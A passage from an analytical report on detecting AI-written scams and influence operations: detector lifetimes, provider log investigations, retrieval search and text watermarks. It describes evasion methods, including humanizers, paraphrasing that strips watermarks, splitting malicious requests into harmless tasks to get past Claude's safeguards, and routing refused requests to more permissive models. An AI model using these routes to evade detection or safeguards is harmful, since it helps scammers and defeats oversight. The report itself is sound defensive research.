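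That ceiling applies only to evidence of AI authorship. A scam still needs a request for money or a password, which most honest notices don't contain, so a frontier model could look for that request instead of judging who wrote the message. Desai and colleagues tested only authorship detection, so their scores don't indicate how well the models would detect scams this way.

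## How long can defenders expect a fingerprint to stay useful?

A fingerprint probably stays useful for a few days to several months against scammers who try to evade it. The range is wide because there is little evidence with dates showing how quickly real operations beat a detector. If scammers don't try to evade it, the fingerprint lasts until a new model writes differently, or until so many honest senders use AI that nearly every flagged message is honest. These estimates are our own, calculated from published figures and a few assumptions.

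### The lifetime model

If adversaries need r days to beat a newly updated detector, and the company then needs another u days to ship a version that works against them, the detector is useful for r/(r + u) of the time.

If u is 60 days, the detector is useful 3% of the time when adversaries need 2 days to adapt (r = 2), 33% when they need 30 days, and 75% when they need 180 days. Faster updates barely help against a very fast adversary. Cutting u to 30 days raises the share from 33% to 50% when r is 30 days, but only from 3% to 6% when r is 2 days.

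An early paper on the spam arms race, *"In vivo" spam filtering*, suggested that defenders could conceal their techniques, build deception into them or speed up deployment. In this model, concealment and deception raise r, and faster deployment lowers u.

The formula assumes that the company starts on the next version only after the current one fails. A company that ships an update every 60 days regardless would do better. If each update forces adversaries to start over, the detector would be useful half the time, instead of a third, against an adversary who needs 30 days to evade it, and all the time against one who needs more than 60.

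### Where the values of r and u come from

Sixty days is a reasonable value for u, judging by Pangram's record. The company released Pangram 3.1 on January 16, 2026, and newer versions on February 27, May 13 and July 29, with gaps of 42, 75 and 77 days. The repair for GPT-5.4 arrived 69 days after that model's release.

But customers don't always get an update when it ships. In September 2026, Pangram's default was still version 3.3.2 from May, the version Nakajima and Mizuno tested, although the more expensive Pangram 4 had been out since July. A customer who waited until Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30 relied on it for 135 days.

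An update may also only partly restore detection. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had language models rewrite passages from mathematics-heavy papers and tested both Pangram versions on them. On proofs by five leading commercial models, version 3.3.2 caught 13% and Pangram 4 caught 36%. This was a hard test, because Pangram excludes mathematical prompts from its own evaluation. When the researchers reset Pangram 4's threshold to allow 0.1% false positives on this kind of writing, it caught 88%. Pangram 4 could already separate most of these proofs from human writing, and resetting the threshold required a sample of known human text but no retraining.

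u also depends on whether the defender can get samples. Pangram reported that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2, which means that 3.2 caught at most half of them. For Pangram 4, the company reports 98.83% across 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder. Detector makers can generate training text with any commercial humanizer, but not with a scam operation's private rewriter, so u could last as long as the operation does.

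The values of r have much weaker support. The low value is 2 days because the agent that Ren and colleagues built needed 10 to 35 attempts per round, which could plausibly take a day or two. The high value of 180 days is a rounded guess based on Stop News, which cut back its AI images at some point in the eight months after OpenAI exposed them. No source gives a dated measurement of a real operation beating an updated detector.

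### Only some adversaries adapt

The share of time a fingerprint stays useful matters only for adversaries who respond to detection, and many don't. In the first round of the experiment by Ren and colleagues, Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI text and 27% of adapted text. If 10% of scam messages come from adversaries who adapt, overall detection is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 27%, or 89%. If half do, it is 62%, and if 90% do, it is 34%. Because these are shares of messages rather than operations, one large operation that adapts can matter more than hundreds of small ones that don't.

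Those figures assume the adapters are always ahead. If they are ahead only until each update arrives, the speed of adaptation matters mainly when most scams come from adapters. With u at 60 days, increasing r from 2 to 180 days raises overall detection from 36% to 80% if 90% of scams come from adapters, but only from 89% to 94% if 10% do.

The table starts from a middle case in which half of scams adapt, r is 30 days, u is 60 days and the beaten detector still catches 27% of adapted text, which gives an average detection rate of 73%. Each row changes one of these inputs.

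| Input | Range | Average detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of scams that adapt | 10% to 90% | 91% to 55% |
| Detection of adapted text before the next update | 3% to 90% | 65% to 94% |
| r | 2 to 180 days | 63% to 87% |
| u | 7 to 180 days | 89% to 66% |

The 3% is roughly what Karr and colleagues measured for Pangram on text run through a commercial humanizer, and the 90% is what Epoch AI measured for text that imitated an author's style. Of the inputs, the share of scams that adapt has the largest effect and the least evidence behind it.

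All the detection rates come from scientific abstracts or passages of about 500 words. Short scam messages give a detector less text to analyze, so the rates are probably all lower in practice.

### Lifetimes by kind of signal

| Signal | Estimated useful life | Observed basis | Adversary's effort | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One public sign, such as a word or the em dash | Weeks to about eight months after publicity | "Delve" began to decline within weeks; Stop News cut its AI images within eight months | One instruction, or a find-and-replace | Moderate |
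| Fixed detector open to queries | Days, against anyone who tries | **No dated observation.** In the lab, an agent beat Pangram after 10 attempts | A few hundred scored texts | High that it fails, low on when |
| Regularly retrained detector | 3% to 75% of the time, against those who adapt | u: 69 days for GPT-5.4. r: **no dated observation** | A new search after each update | Low |
| Signals pooled over many texts | Probably months or longer | **No dated observation.** In the lab, an adaptive detector caught 99% in the third round | Varying the style of a whole operation, or splitting it across many accounts | Low |

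The first row applies only to people with a reason to remove the sign. The estimate for pooled signals is a judgment based on the effort needed to hide them. An adversary can disguise one message with a single rewrite, but to hide a pattern across thousands of messages, they must make the messages differ from one another believably.

A new model release can make a fingerprint stop working even if no adversary adapts. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors, trained on all of a company's earlier versions, collapsed on 2 of 20 new ones. If each release has a 10% chance of breaking a detector, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% at the seventh release. At OpenAI's pace of 13 versions in the three years after the first one tested, seven releases take about 19 months. However, two failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, so a failure could become more likely than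 not after as few as two releases or only after more than fifty.

A detector trained on just one version is much more fragile. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of earlier and later versions from the same company. In 47 of them, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites.

Running many detectors together gives some protection but produces more false positives. With 22 detectors, all built before Muse-Glimmer came out, Nakajima and Mizuno would have caught 82% of that model's rewrites instead of 3.8%.

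### When honest senders use AI too

A million messages might include 1,000 AI-written scams and 999,000 honest messages. If people used AI to write 30% of the honest ones, a perfect detector of AI text would flag those 299,700 messages along with the scams. Only 1,000 of the 300,700 flagged messages, or 0.33%, would be scams.

A flag for AI authorship multiplies the odds that a message is a scam by at most 1/q, where q is the fraction of honest mail written by AI. If 0.1% of all messages are scams, at most 9% of flagged messages are scams when q is 1%, and at most 1% are when q is 10%. When q is 30%, the flag can only roughly triple the odds.

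The 30% figure for email is an assumption, but it is similar to estimates for other writing, such as 31% for good-quality web text from August 2026. In arXiv mathematics papers, Huang and colleagues' detector flagged almost no prose passages as AI before 2023 and 23.1% in August 2026.

If scammers disguise their text and honest senders don't, a flagged message can be less likely to be a scam than an unflagged one. In this example, a detector that catches 96% of ordinary AI text flags 28.8% of the honest messages. If every scammer adapts and the detector catches 27% of their messages, it flags a slightly smaller share of scams than of honest messages.

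A detector's own mistakes matter much less than its correct flags on honest AI-written mail. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for that version, reports false-positive rates of 0.00% to 0.49% on 12 kinds of human writing. Even the highest rate would add only about 3,400 wrong flags to the 299,700 correct ones. But none of the 12 kinds is email, and the card lists templated or automated writing, which describes many bank notices, as more prone to false positives. Error rates can also rise on new material. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which made almost no mistakes on older human documents, flagged 0.5% of newer news articles that Pangram had judged human, though some of those articles may really have been AI-written.

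A flagged message is much more likely to be a scam if the defender has already narrowed the search by other means. Suppose a group of linked accounts has sent 1,000 messages, of which 500 are AI-written scams and 500 are legitimate, and 30% of the legitimate messages are also AI-written. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 650 messages, and 77% of them would be scams. As legitimate AI use spreads, the fingerprint will first lose its value for screening all mail, but it will keep some value for sorting messages already under suspicion.

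### How fast detectors decay in malware, spam and bot detection

Security researchers have measured decay in other detectors for longer, so their figures are a useful check.

| Field | Published measurement |
| --- | --- |
| Android malware | F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months |
| Android malware | A leading detector kept high accuracy for one year |
| Android malware, with continual retraining | Detection rate fell to almost 20% in October 2012 and was back near 100% in August 2013 |
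| Twitter bots | Accuracy of 48% on a new dataset, against a claimed 95% |

The first figure comes from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), which trained a classifier on a year of apps. If the classifier's F1 kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would halve in about 16 months. The one-year figure comes from *A Preliminary Study On the Sustainability of Android Malware Detection* (2018). The third comes from *Fast & Furious* (2022), whose classifier collapsed despite regular updates, much as text detectors have on certain new models.

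A few features can also cause most of a classifier's decay. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traced most of one malware classifier's decline to about 100 unstable features and tested versions that limited the weight of those features. A text detector could similarly limit the weight of signs of AI writing that people already discuss in public.

*SpamDam* (2024) tested four text-message spam filters on later messages and found that their detection rates fell at very different speeds. The two trained on more recent data declined less. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, set out to measure the same effect in email filters.

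*A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification* (2018) reports the 48% figure for bots second-hand. The figure depends on human judges, who may have been wrong, and the dataset changed as well as the date. *LOBO* (2018) offers firmer evidence. Its classifier was over 97% accurate on familiar kinds of Twitter bot but generalized poorly to kinds left out of its training. More data may not fix this. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) reviews work that used the same held-out test and reports that even a classifier trained on 1.5 million accounts and 22 classes of bot could not identify new classes.

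Bots seem to have changed more slowly. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) dates the first wave, of simple bots, to before about 2011 and the third to 2016 onward, so the second lasted roughly five years. It also concludes that the newest bots are hard to distinguish from real accounts one at a time, which is a reason to pool evidence across accounts.

These measurements suggest that without updates, a detector loses much of its value over months or a few years. They don't measure r, because they average over everyone, including attackers who never reacted, and they also reflect ordinary changes in apps and messages. Text fingerprints could fade faster than malware signals among people who do react, because a scammer can reword a message freely, while malware has to keep doing something harmful on the device.

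Malware researchers also worked out how to measure decay fairly. *TESSERACT* (2018) showed that randomly mixing old and new samples inflates a classifier's results, because the classifier trains on relatives of the "future" malware it is tested on. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), proposes a score called area under time, which summarizes performance over successive periods. A perfect classifier that never decays scores 1. For a detector that is either perfect or useless at any given time, the score equals r/(r + u).

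*TESSERACT* also warns against taking harmless and malicious samples from different periods, since a classifier may learn to tell the periods apart. AI-text detectors are prone to this problem because most use human text from before 2022, as Huang and colleagues note, and newer AI text. Having a model rewrite the old texts keeps the subject matter the same but doesn't provide human writing from 2026.

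### The data that would replace the assumptions

We lack dated field measurements that group scam operations by the month they started. An overall detection rate can hide the decay completely. Suppose 100 new operations start every month, and each sends the same number of messages every month for six months. After three months, each learns to evade the detector, and the share of its messages caught falls from 96% to 27%. Half of each month's messages come from operations that already evade the detector, so the overall rate stays at about 62%. Grouping operations by starting month would show the drop in each group's fourth month.

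The defender would have to find the operations through something other than style, such as victim reports or a shared payment account, because a cohort found by style would leave out the operations that hid their style best. Comparing each cohort's weekly detection rates with the dates of detector updates would give r, u and the share of scams that adapt. A sample of honest mail from the same weeks would give the false-positive rate, although estimating how much of that mail is AI-written would require evidence besides the detector, such as asking the senders.

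Mail providers and large platforms are best placed to do this, but they would need to keep old detectors running to tell a change in the scams from a change in the software. That may not be possible with a commercial detector. Pangram, for example, has retired version 3.3.2, so its customers can no longer test new scams against the version they were using in June.

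## What can AI providers learn from their own logs?

An AI company can often learn from its logs who is running an operation and why, because operators tend to include this information in their prompts. The logs record the instructions used to produce a text, and rewriting the text later doesn't change them. But the logs cover only the company's own models, and an operator who loses an account can open another or switch to an open-weight model that no company monitors. The logs also contain the conversations of everyone else who uses the service.

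### What operators type in

An outside detector receives only the finished message. The provider whose model wrote it also has the prompts, their order, any uploaded files, the account's sign-up and payment details, the time of each request, and the original text before anyone edited it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Anthropic's Claude to write news for a local radio station. The operator told Claude to include talking points against France and to drop the formatting habits that make text look AI-written. Anthropic had a record of that instruction, just as OpenAI had a record of the scam network's request about em dashes.

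Providers' logs can also contain operators' internal documents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans worried about electricity prices and had uploaded a report on setting up social media profiles that platforms wouldn't detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose staff had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim. The reports included a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment. Some users directly revealed what they did, for example by asking for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer".

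| Operation | What the provider could see | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladeshi fake news (Anthropic) | One person rotating through 29 accounts, with a program that asked for 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts at a time | Videos on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels |
| Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) | Orders for exactly 50 tweets that should look spontaneous | Supporters praising a minister |
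| "Hong Kong" consulting firm (OpenAI) | Prompts in mainland China's script, mostly during mainland business hours | A company website and LinkedIn profiles |
| Indonesian romance scam (OpenAI) | Reports on victims, staff and expected takings | Ads for a dating service |

Account details can directly tie a chatbot user to an attack. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an email address used to register for ChatGPT had also reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

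Providers can also compare published text with their models' output. Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's output word for word. Such matches seem to be rare. In a related Russian operation, Anthropic found one exact match, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, while headlines elsewhere differed slightly from Claude's. Google's analysts reported finding none of the propaganda that Gemini had helped write. The comparison can also rule out a provider's model as the source. OpenAI reported that a network spreading false claims about ChatGPT's security did not appear to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

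A provider may see a campaign while its operators are still planning it, before a social media platform has anything to examine, but it sees much less of what happens afterward. OpenAI's figures for the romance scam suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but they come mainly from the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI could not verify them.

### From a flag to a ban

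Investigations usually start with an automated classifier that reads traffic, or with a tip. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led investigators to a platform selling hidden access to Claude. The radio station case started with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, and the Kenyan case with one from OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators then review what the account did, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban it, and use the findings to improve detection.

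A classifier alone cannot pick out the accounts engaged in misuse, because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to scammers or propagandists. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9,000 bad accounts and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Providers can narrow down the flagged accounts by looking for links between them. Suppose half of the bad accounts share a payment card, a prompt template or a relay server with another flagged account, and 1% of the harmless ones do. Keeping only the linked accounts leaves 4,500 bad ones and 1,000 harmless ones, few enough for people to start reading, but it misses the other half of the bad accounts. The 1% is also optimistic for relay servers, because many honest people use the same VPNs as criminals.

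OpenAI also says it looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges, because many of threat actors' requests, such as translating a text or fixing code, are the same as everyone else's. The case of a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps shows why this matters. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, whom the apps had promised human company. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single conversation. But the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documents described a feature for fooling app-store reviewers.

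After a ban, the provider can share what it found. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publisher identities behind the dating apps, and told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. It also published a hosting identifier that ties about 70 fake news sites, all run by a French advertising agency, to one account. A platform can act on a domain or an identifier without having to judge the writing. Reports can also help competitors. After Anthropic exposed one operation in 2025, OpenAI recognized the people behind it as a group it had banned the year before.

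By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in about 20 months. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Neither figure measures how much misuse went unnoticed.

### Searching stored outputs for a match

A provider could also use its log to detect text its model wrote. In the 2023 paper that introduced their paraphraser, Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval-based detection, in which a provider stores everything its model writes and lets people check suspect text against the collection. A program finds the stored output most similar to the suspect text and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Unaltered AI text matches its stored copy perfectly. A paraphrase scores lower, but usually still higher than unrelated human writing.

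Krishna and colleagues tested two measures of similarity. One used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The other was BM25, an older search-engine formula that scores shared words, giving rare ones more weight. They tested both on answers of about 300 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), using their paraphraser's heaviest setting, a 1% false-positive rate and a database of 3,000 answers.

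| Detector | GPT-2, untouched | GPT-2, paraphrased | GPT-3.5, untouched | GPT-3.5, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search by shared words | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Search by meaning | 100% | 87.7% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0% |

The word search did better than the meaning search, probably because names, numbers and technical terms survive a paraphrase. Its results also barely changed when the researchers mixed in about 43,000 other chatbot responses.

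When Krishna and colleagues grew a database of passages in the style of old books from 1 million to 15 million, the largest size they tried, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3%. With passages in the style of Wikipedia, it fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, so the share of missed paraphrases almost doubled. In their discussion of limitations, they call the loss "quite small" and cite only the old-books result. Scam messages repeat a few stock themes, so their detection could well decline more like that of the Wikipedia-style passages.

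Short texts are harder to match. With a database of 2 million entries, the search caught less than 25% of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens. Its results improved with length and began to level off at around 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. Many text-message scams are shorter than that.

Providers can store and search their logs without much difficulty. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output took up about 5 terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk, and that a laptop could search a month of it in 130 seconds. The harder problem is that human-written text can resemble a stored output by chance. If a human-written text had a one-in-a-billion chance of being similar enough to any given output to be flagged, about 1.5% of human texts would match something in a log of 15 million outputs. In a log of 2 billion, roughly ChatGPT's monthly visits at the time, 86% would.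 To bring that down to 1%, the provider would have to require a much closer match, and it would then miss more paraphrased outputs.

That calculation treats the stored texts as unrelated. Texts on popular subjects would match by chance more often, and long texts full of unusual details would do so less often. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting users restrict the search to the period when someone probably generated the text. Searching a single day in the example would reduce the chance matches to about 6%.

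### Later tests and the missing public lookup

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* reports that paraphrasing a text five times in succession can cut the accuracy of retrieval-based detection by 75%. It also notes that nobody had settled whether the search had failed or the fifth version no longer meant the same thing as the original. The distinction matters less for scammers, who don't need to preserve the exact meaning.

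Independent researchers can't easily test the method at full scale. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that collecting a billion ChatGPT responses would cost about $1 million, and thought only a provider with its own database would run such an experiment. No provider appears to have published the results of one.

No major provider appears to let the public search its text logs. European regulators came close to requiring some form of logging. The EU's AI Act obliges providers to mark AI-generated content, and in June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code on how to comply. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft required fingerprinting (here, storing a compact digital summary of each output) or logging "where necessary", while the final version makes them optional. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that either would need a registry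 database. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed the code (European Commission, 2026).

Signatories must offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their systems, but the tool can rely on watermarks and signed metadata. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that plain text cannot carry metadata and that the code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking. A 100-token scam message therefore needs no mark, although it is long enough for the kind of search that Krishna and colleagues tested.

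Under the code, providers also should not keep what people submit to the checking tool. This protects a teacher who uploads a student's essay, but it also prevents providers from spotting evaders by their repeated queries, one of the defenses Krishna and colleagues proposed.

### What the logs miss

Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave nothing in any AI provider's logs. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models running locally. OpenAI saw signs of this only because the user kept using ChatGPT for office work.

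Some adversaries do not switch to other models. The accounts that posed as Americans in 2026 also came from China, and OpenAI could not tell why they were still using an American model.

Other operators divide the work among models from different providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform behind the chikungunya application sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Each provider then sees part of the operation, and the most revealing part goes to the provider whose model refuses least.

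Banned users with money or persistence soon regain access. Anthropic says operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to collect training data for their own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator was back within days of the bans. That is one of the few dated observations of how fast a real adversary reacts, although it concerns regaining access rather than disguising text.

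An account doesn't always correspond to one person, either. A French-speaking hacker attacked political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call a model. The traffic looked as if it came from the companies that owned the keys. Another account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its log mixed their requests together.

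Harmless-looking requests can get past safeguards even when the account is genuine. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building spyware, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the job into small web-development tasks over several sessions.

The published record is also selective, because companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, and the 832 hacking accounts are those with enough detail for a thorough analysis. The companies also have interests in the subject, and some of Anthropic's largest numbers concern rivals copying its models. None of these reports includes the number of accounts the company banned by mistake.

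### Whose words are in the log

Investigating misuse means reading conversations, including some from people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic reports that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude while those customers believed they were using a Chinese model. As a result, Anthropic's investigators came across surveillance footage tracking one person through Chengdu and an engineer's live passwords.

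Victims also appear in the logs. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to run them. A victim who pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine leaves the scammer's text in the log. Krishna and colleagues' basic method searches only outputs, but they also propose including prompts, to catch people who generate a long text in pieces. If a provider searches prompts too, a match on a scam message might lead to someone who was trying to avoid the scam.

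Matches can also mislead when the text didn't originate with the model. Models sometimes reproduce famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, so a search would attribute Lincoln's words to a chatbot. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data too and discounting anything that appears in both. That wouldn't help someone who asked a model to fix the commas in their own letter. A malicious user could also have a model repeat another person's new essay, which would put a perfect match in the log. A match shows only that the model produced similar text, so an investigator still needs the account and the prompt to find out why.

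Even a yes-or-no lookup reveals something about other users. A manager with an anonymous complaint could check whether a chatbot had written it, and a "yes" might identify the author if only one employee uses chatbots. Krishna and colleagues propose capping queries and limiting access to vetted users, such as teachers, who agree not to misuse the lookup. Vetting would help more against casual snooping than against an institution with a reason to look.

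Providers can study their logs while reading fewer conversations. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to summarize conversations without personal details, groups similar ones, and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic said Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, though no single conversation broke the rules. The method suits large campaigns with a repeated pattern, but a single fraudster with one account would fall below the minimum size.

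### Should providers keep logs for longer?

In 2023, OpenAI kept conversations for 30 days to check for abuse, even if users had deleted them. Some operations last longer than that. The Bangladeshi operator queued fake-news videos for release a month or more ahead, so a provider with a 30-day log might already have deleted the scripts by the time anyone complained about the videos. Investigators also need earlier requests to recognize a pattern in ones that look harmless individually, and they can't do that once the earlier sessions are deleted.

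Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing. The platform that served the virologists used such a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the provider can't look up what the same customer asked last week. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires some data retention and checks on users' identities.

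Krishna and colleagues add that a log could clear a company or person wrongly accused of producing a harmful text. They also think detection would justify refusing deletion requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has exceptions for purposes such as legal claims and legal obligations. That argument seems weak for a database of everyone's conversations, because the exceptions better fit a company that keeps particular records for a particular dispute than one that keeps everything in case a dispute arises.

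The main objection to longer retention is that stored conversations may not stay under the provider's control. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, whose conversations it had never stored. Hackers or hostile governments could also seek stored conversations, including those of dissidents.

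Longer retention would also catch the least careful people first. Anyone planning a serious operation can switch to an open-weight model, but most ordinary users won't, so the extra months of logs would increasingly be innocent conversations.

Much of the evidence that linked accounts in the published cases came from a sign-up address, a relay network, shared hosting and a prompt template still in use, rather than from old text. A provider could keep such account data longer than conversations, and keep full conversations only for accounts that a classifier or a tip has flagged. It would then lose the early history of an operation from before anyone suspected it. The companies could show how much that history matters by publishing how many of their cases depended on conversations more than 30 days old, but none of these reports gives that number.

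## What do watermarks and provenance records add?

A watermark is a statistical signal that an AI company puts into its model's choice of words. It lets the company recognize the model's text without storing or searching anyone's conversations, and it can stay readable when the company releases a new model. But moderate editing removes most of the signal, short messages carry too little of it, and people who run open-weight models can leave it out. Signed records attached to images and videos are even easier to lose. EU law now requires marks in AI-generated text, unlike California law, but neither law does much about people who misuse AI on purpose.

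### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several acceptable next words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose between them. A watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding words. The text looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the computed numbers.

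*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme that uses a key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list for each new word. The program slightly raises the model's scores for green words before it picks one. To check a text, the detector repeats the splits and counts the green words.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each word and a text has 200 words. Someone writing without the key would use about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. A text with 130 green words is 30 above that average, so its z-score, the number of standard deviations above chance, is 30/7.1, or 4.2. Only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should score above 4, although *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that this test gives more false positives in practice than the formula predicts.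 A 1% false-positive rate requires a z-score of 2.33, or 117 green words.

The z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. A 50-word message with the same 65% share of green words scores 2.1, just short of the 1% threshold. Ten different messages like that from one campaign would score 6.7 together, but ten copies of one message would give no more evidence than one.

The watermark also works only where the model has several good options for the next token. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, so the key can't affect the choice.

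### Watermarks in use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses words by a knockout tournament. It draws candidates from the model's usual probabilities, and in every round the key assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1, with a 1 beating a 0. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the tournament is a single round between two draws. If the key assigns "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", so "overcast" wins 75% of the time. The assignments change with the preceding words, so over many contexts neither word is favored on average. The detector averages the 0s and 1s across the text and looks for an average above one-half.

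Google put its SynthID-Text watermark into Gemini in 2024 and found no difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses across about 20 million responses, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Google ran that comparison itself and published only the totals, but outside tests of the open-source version had similar results. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, had two open-weight models answer 500 prompts with and without the watermark. The watermark changed the prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did.

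Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide in every Claude model it has launched since August 2, 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists many older models as marked too. OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, in October. It covers ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for users in the EU, and business customers using the API can opt in anywhere (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

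### What survives shortening and editing

OpenAI's own test figures appear in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The table lists them beside Nemecek and colleagues' results for SynthID-Text.

| Watermark and text | Caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- |
| textGrain, 200 tokens (Rijo) | about 80% |
| textGrain, a quarter of the words changed (Rijo) | 17% |
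| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens (Nemecek and colleagues) | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, 400 tokens (Nemecek and colleagues) | 56–59% |

The table doesn't show that textGrain is the better scheme, because OpenAI tested its own system. Nemecek and colleagues also used two fairly small models and a plain average instead of SynthID-Text's trained detector, so 39% may be too low for Gemini or Claude.

SynthID-Text was barely better than guessing on code, with an AUROC of 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, and most were short. The watermark would therefore add little to the comments and function names that malware analysts already look for.

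Changing a quarter of the words weakens detection so much because the detector needs the preceding words as well as the word itself. In the green-list example, a word counts as evidence only if it and the word before it are both unchanged. If the edits fall at random, that is true of 0.75², or 56%, of words, and the z-score drops from 4.2 to 2.4, right at the threshold. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) runs SynthID-Text on an open-weight model, in a setup that uses the four preceding tokens. With that window, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of words would still count, the z-score would be about 1, and the detector would catch about 9% of such texts. Real edits come in clumps and leave longer stretches intact, so detection should usually be a little better than this.

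A designer can avoid the problem by using one fixed green list for the whole text, but outsiders can work out a fixed list more easily, and it didn't protect the mark from paraphrasing either. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) had a small open-weight model paraphrase marked text from three schemes. For the fixed list, all 41 paraphrases of texts that the detector had caught lost the mark. For SynthID-Text, 58 of 59 did. The detectors were weak before any paraphrasing, though, and the one for SynthID-Text caught only 6 of 30 untouched texts. Tamim and Khan also cite WaterPark, a much larger benchmark, in which SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% on unaltered marked text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. One pass through ChatGPT reduced detection rates for all ten of the benchmark's schemes to below 30%.

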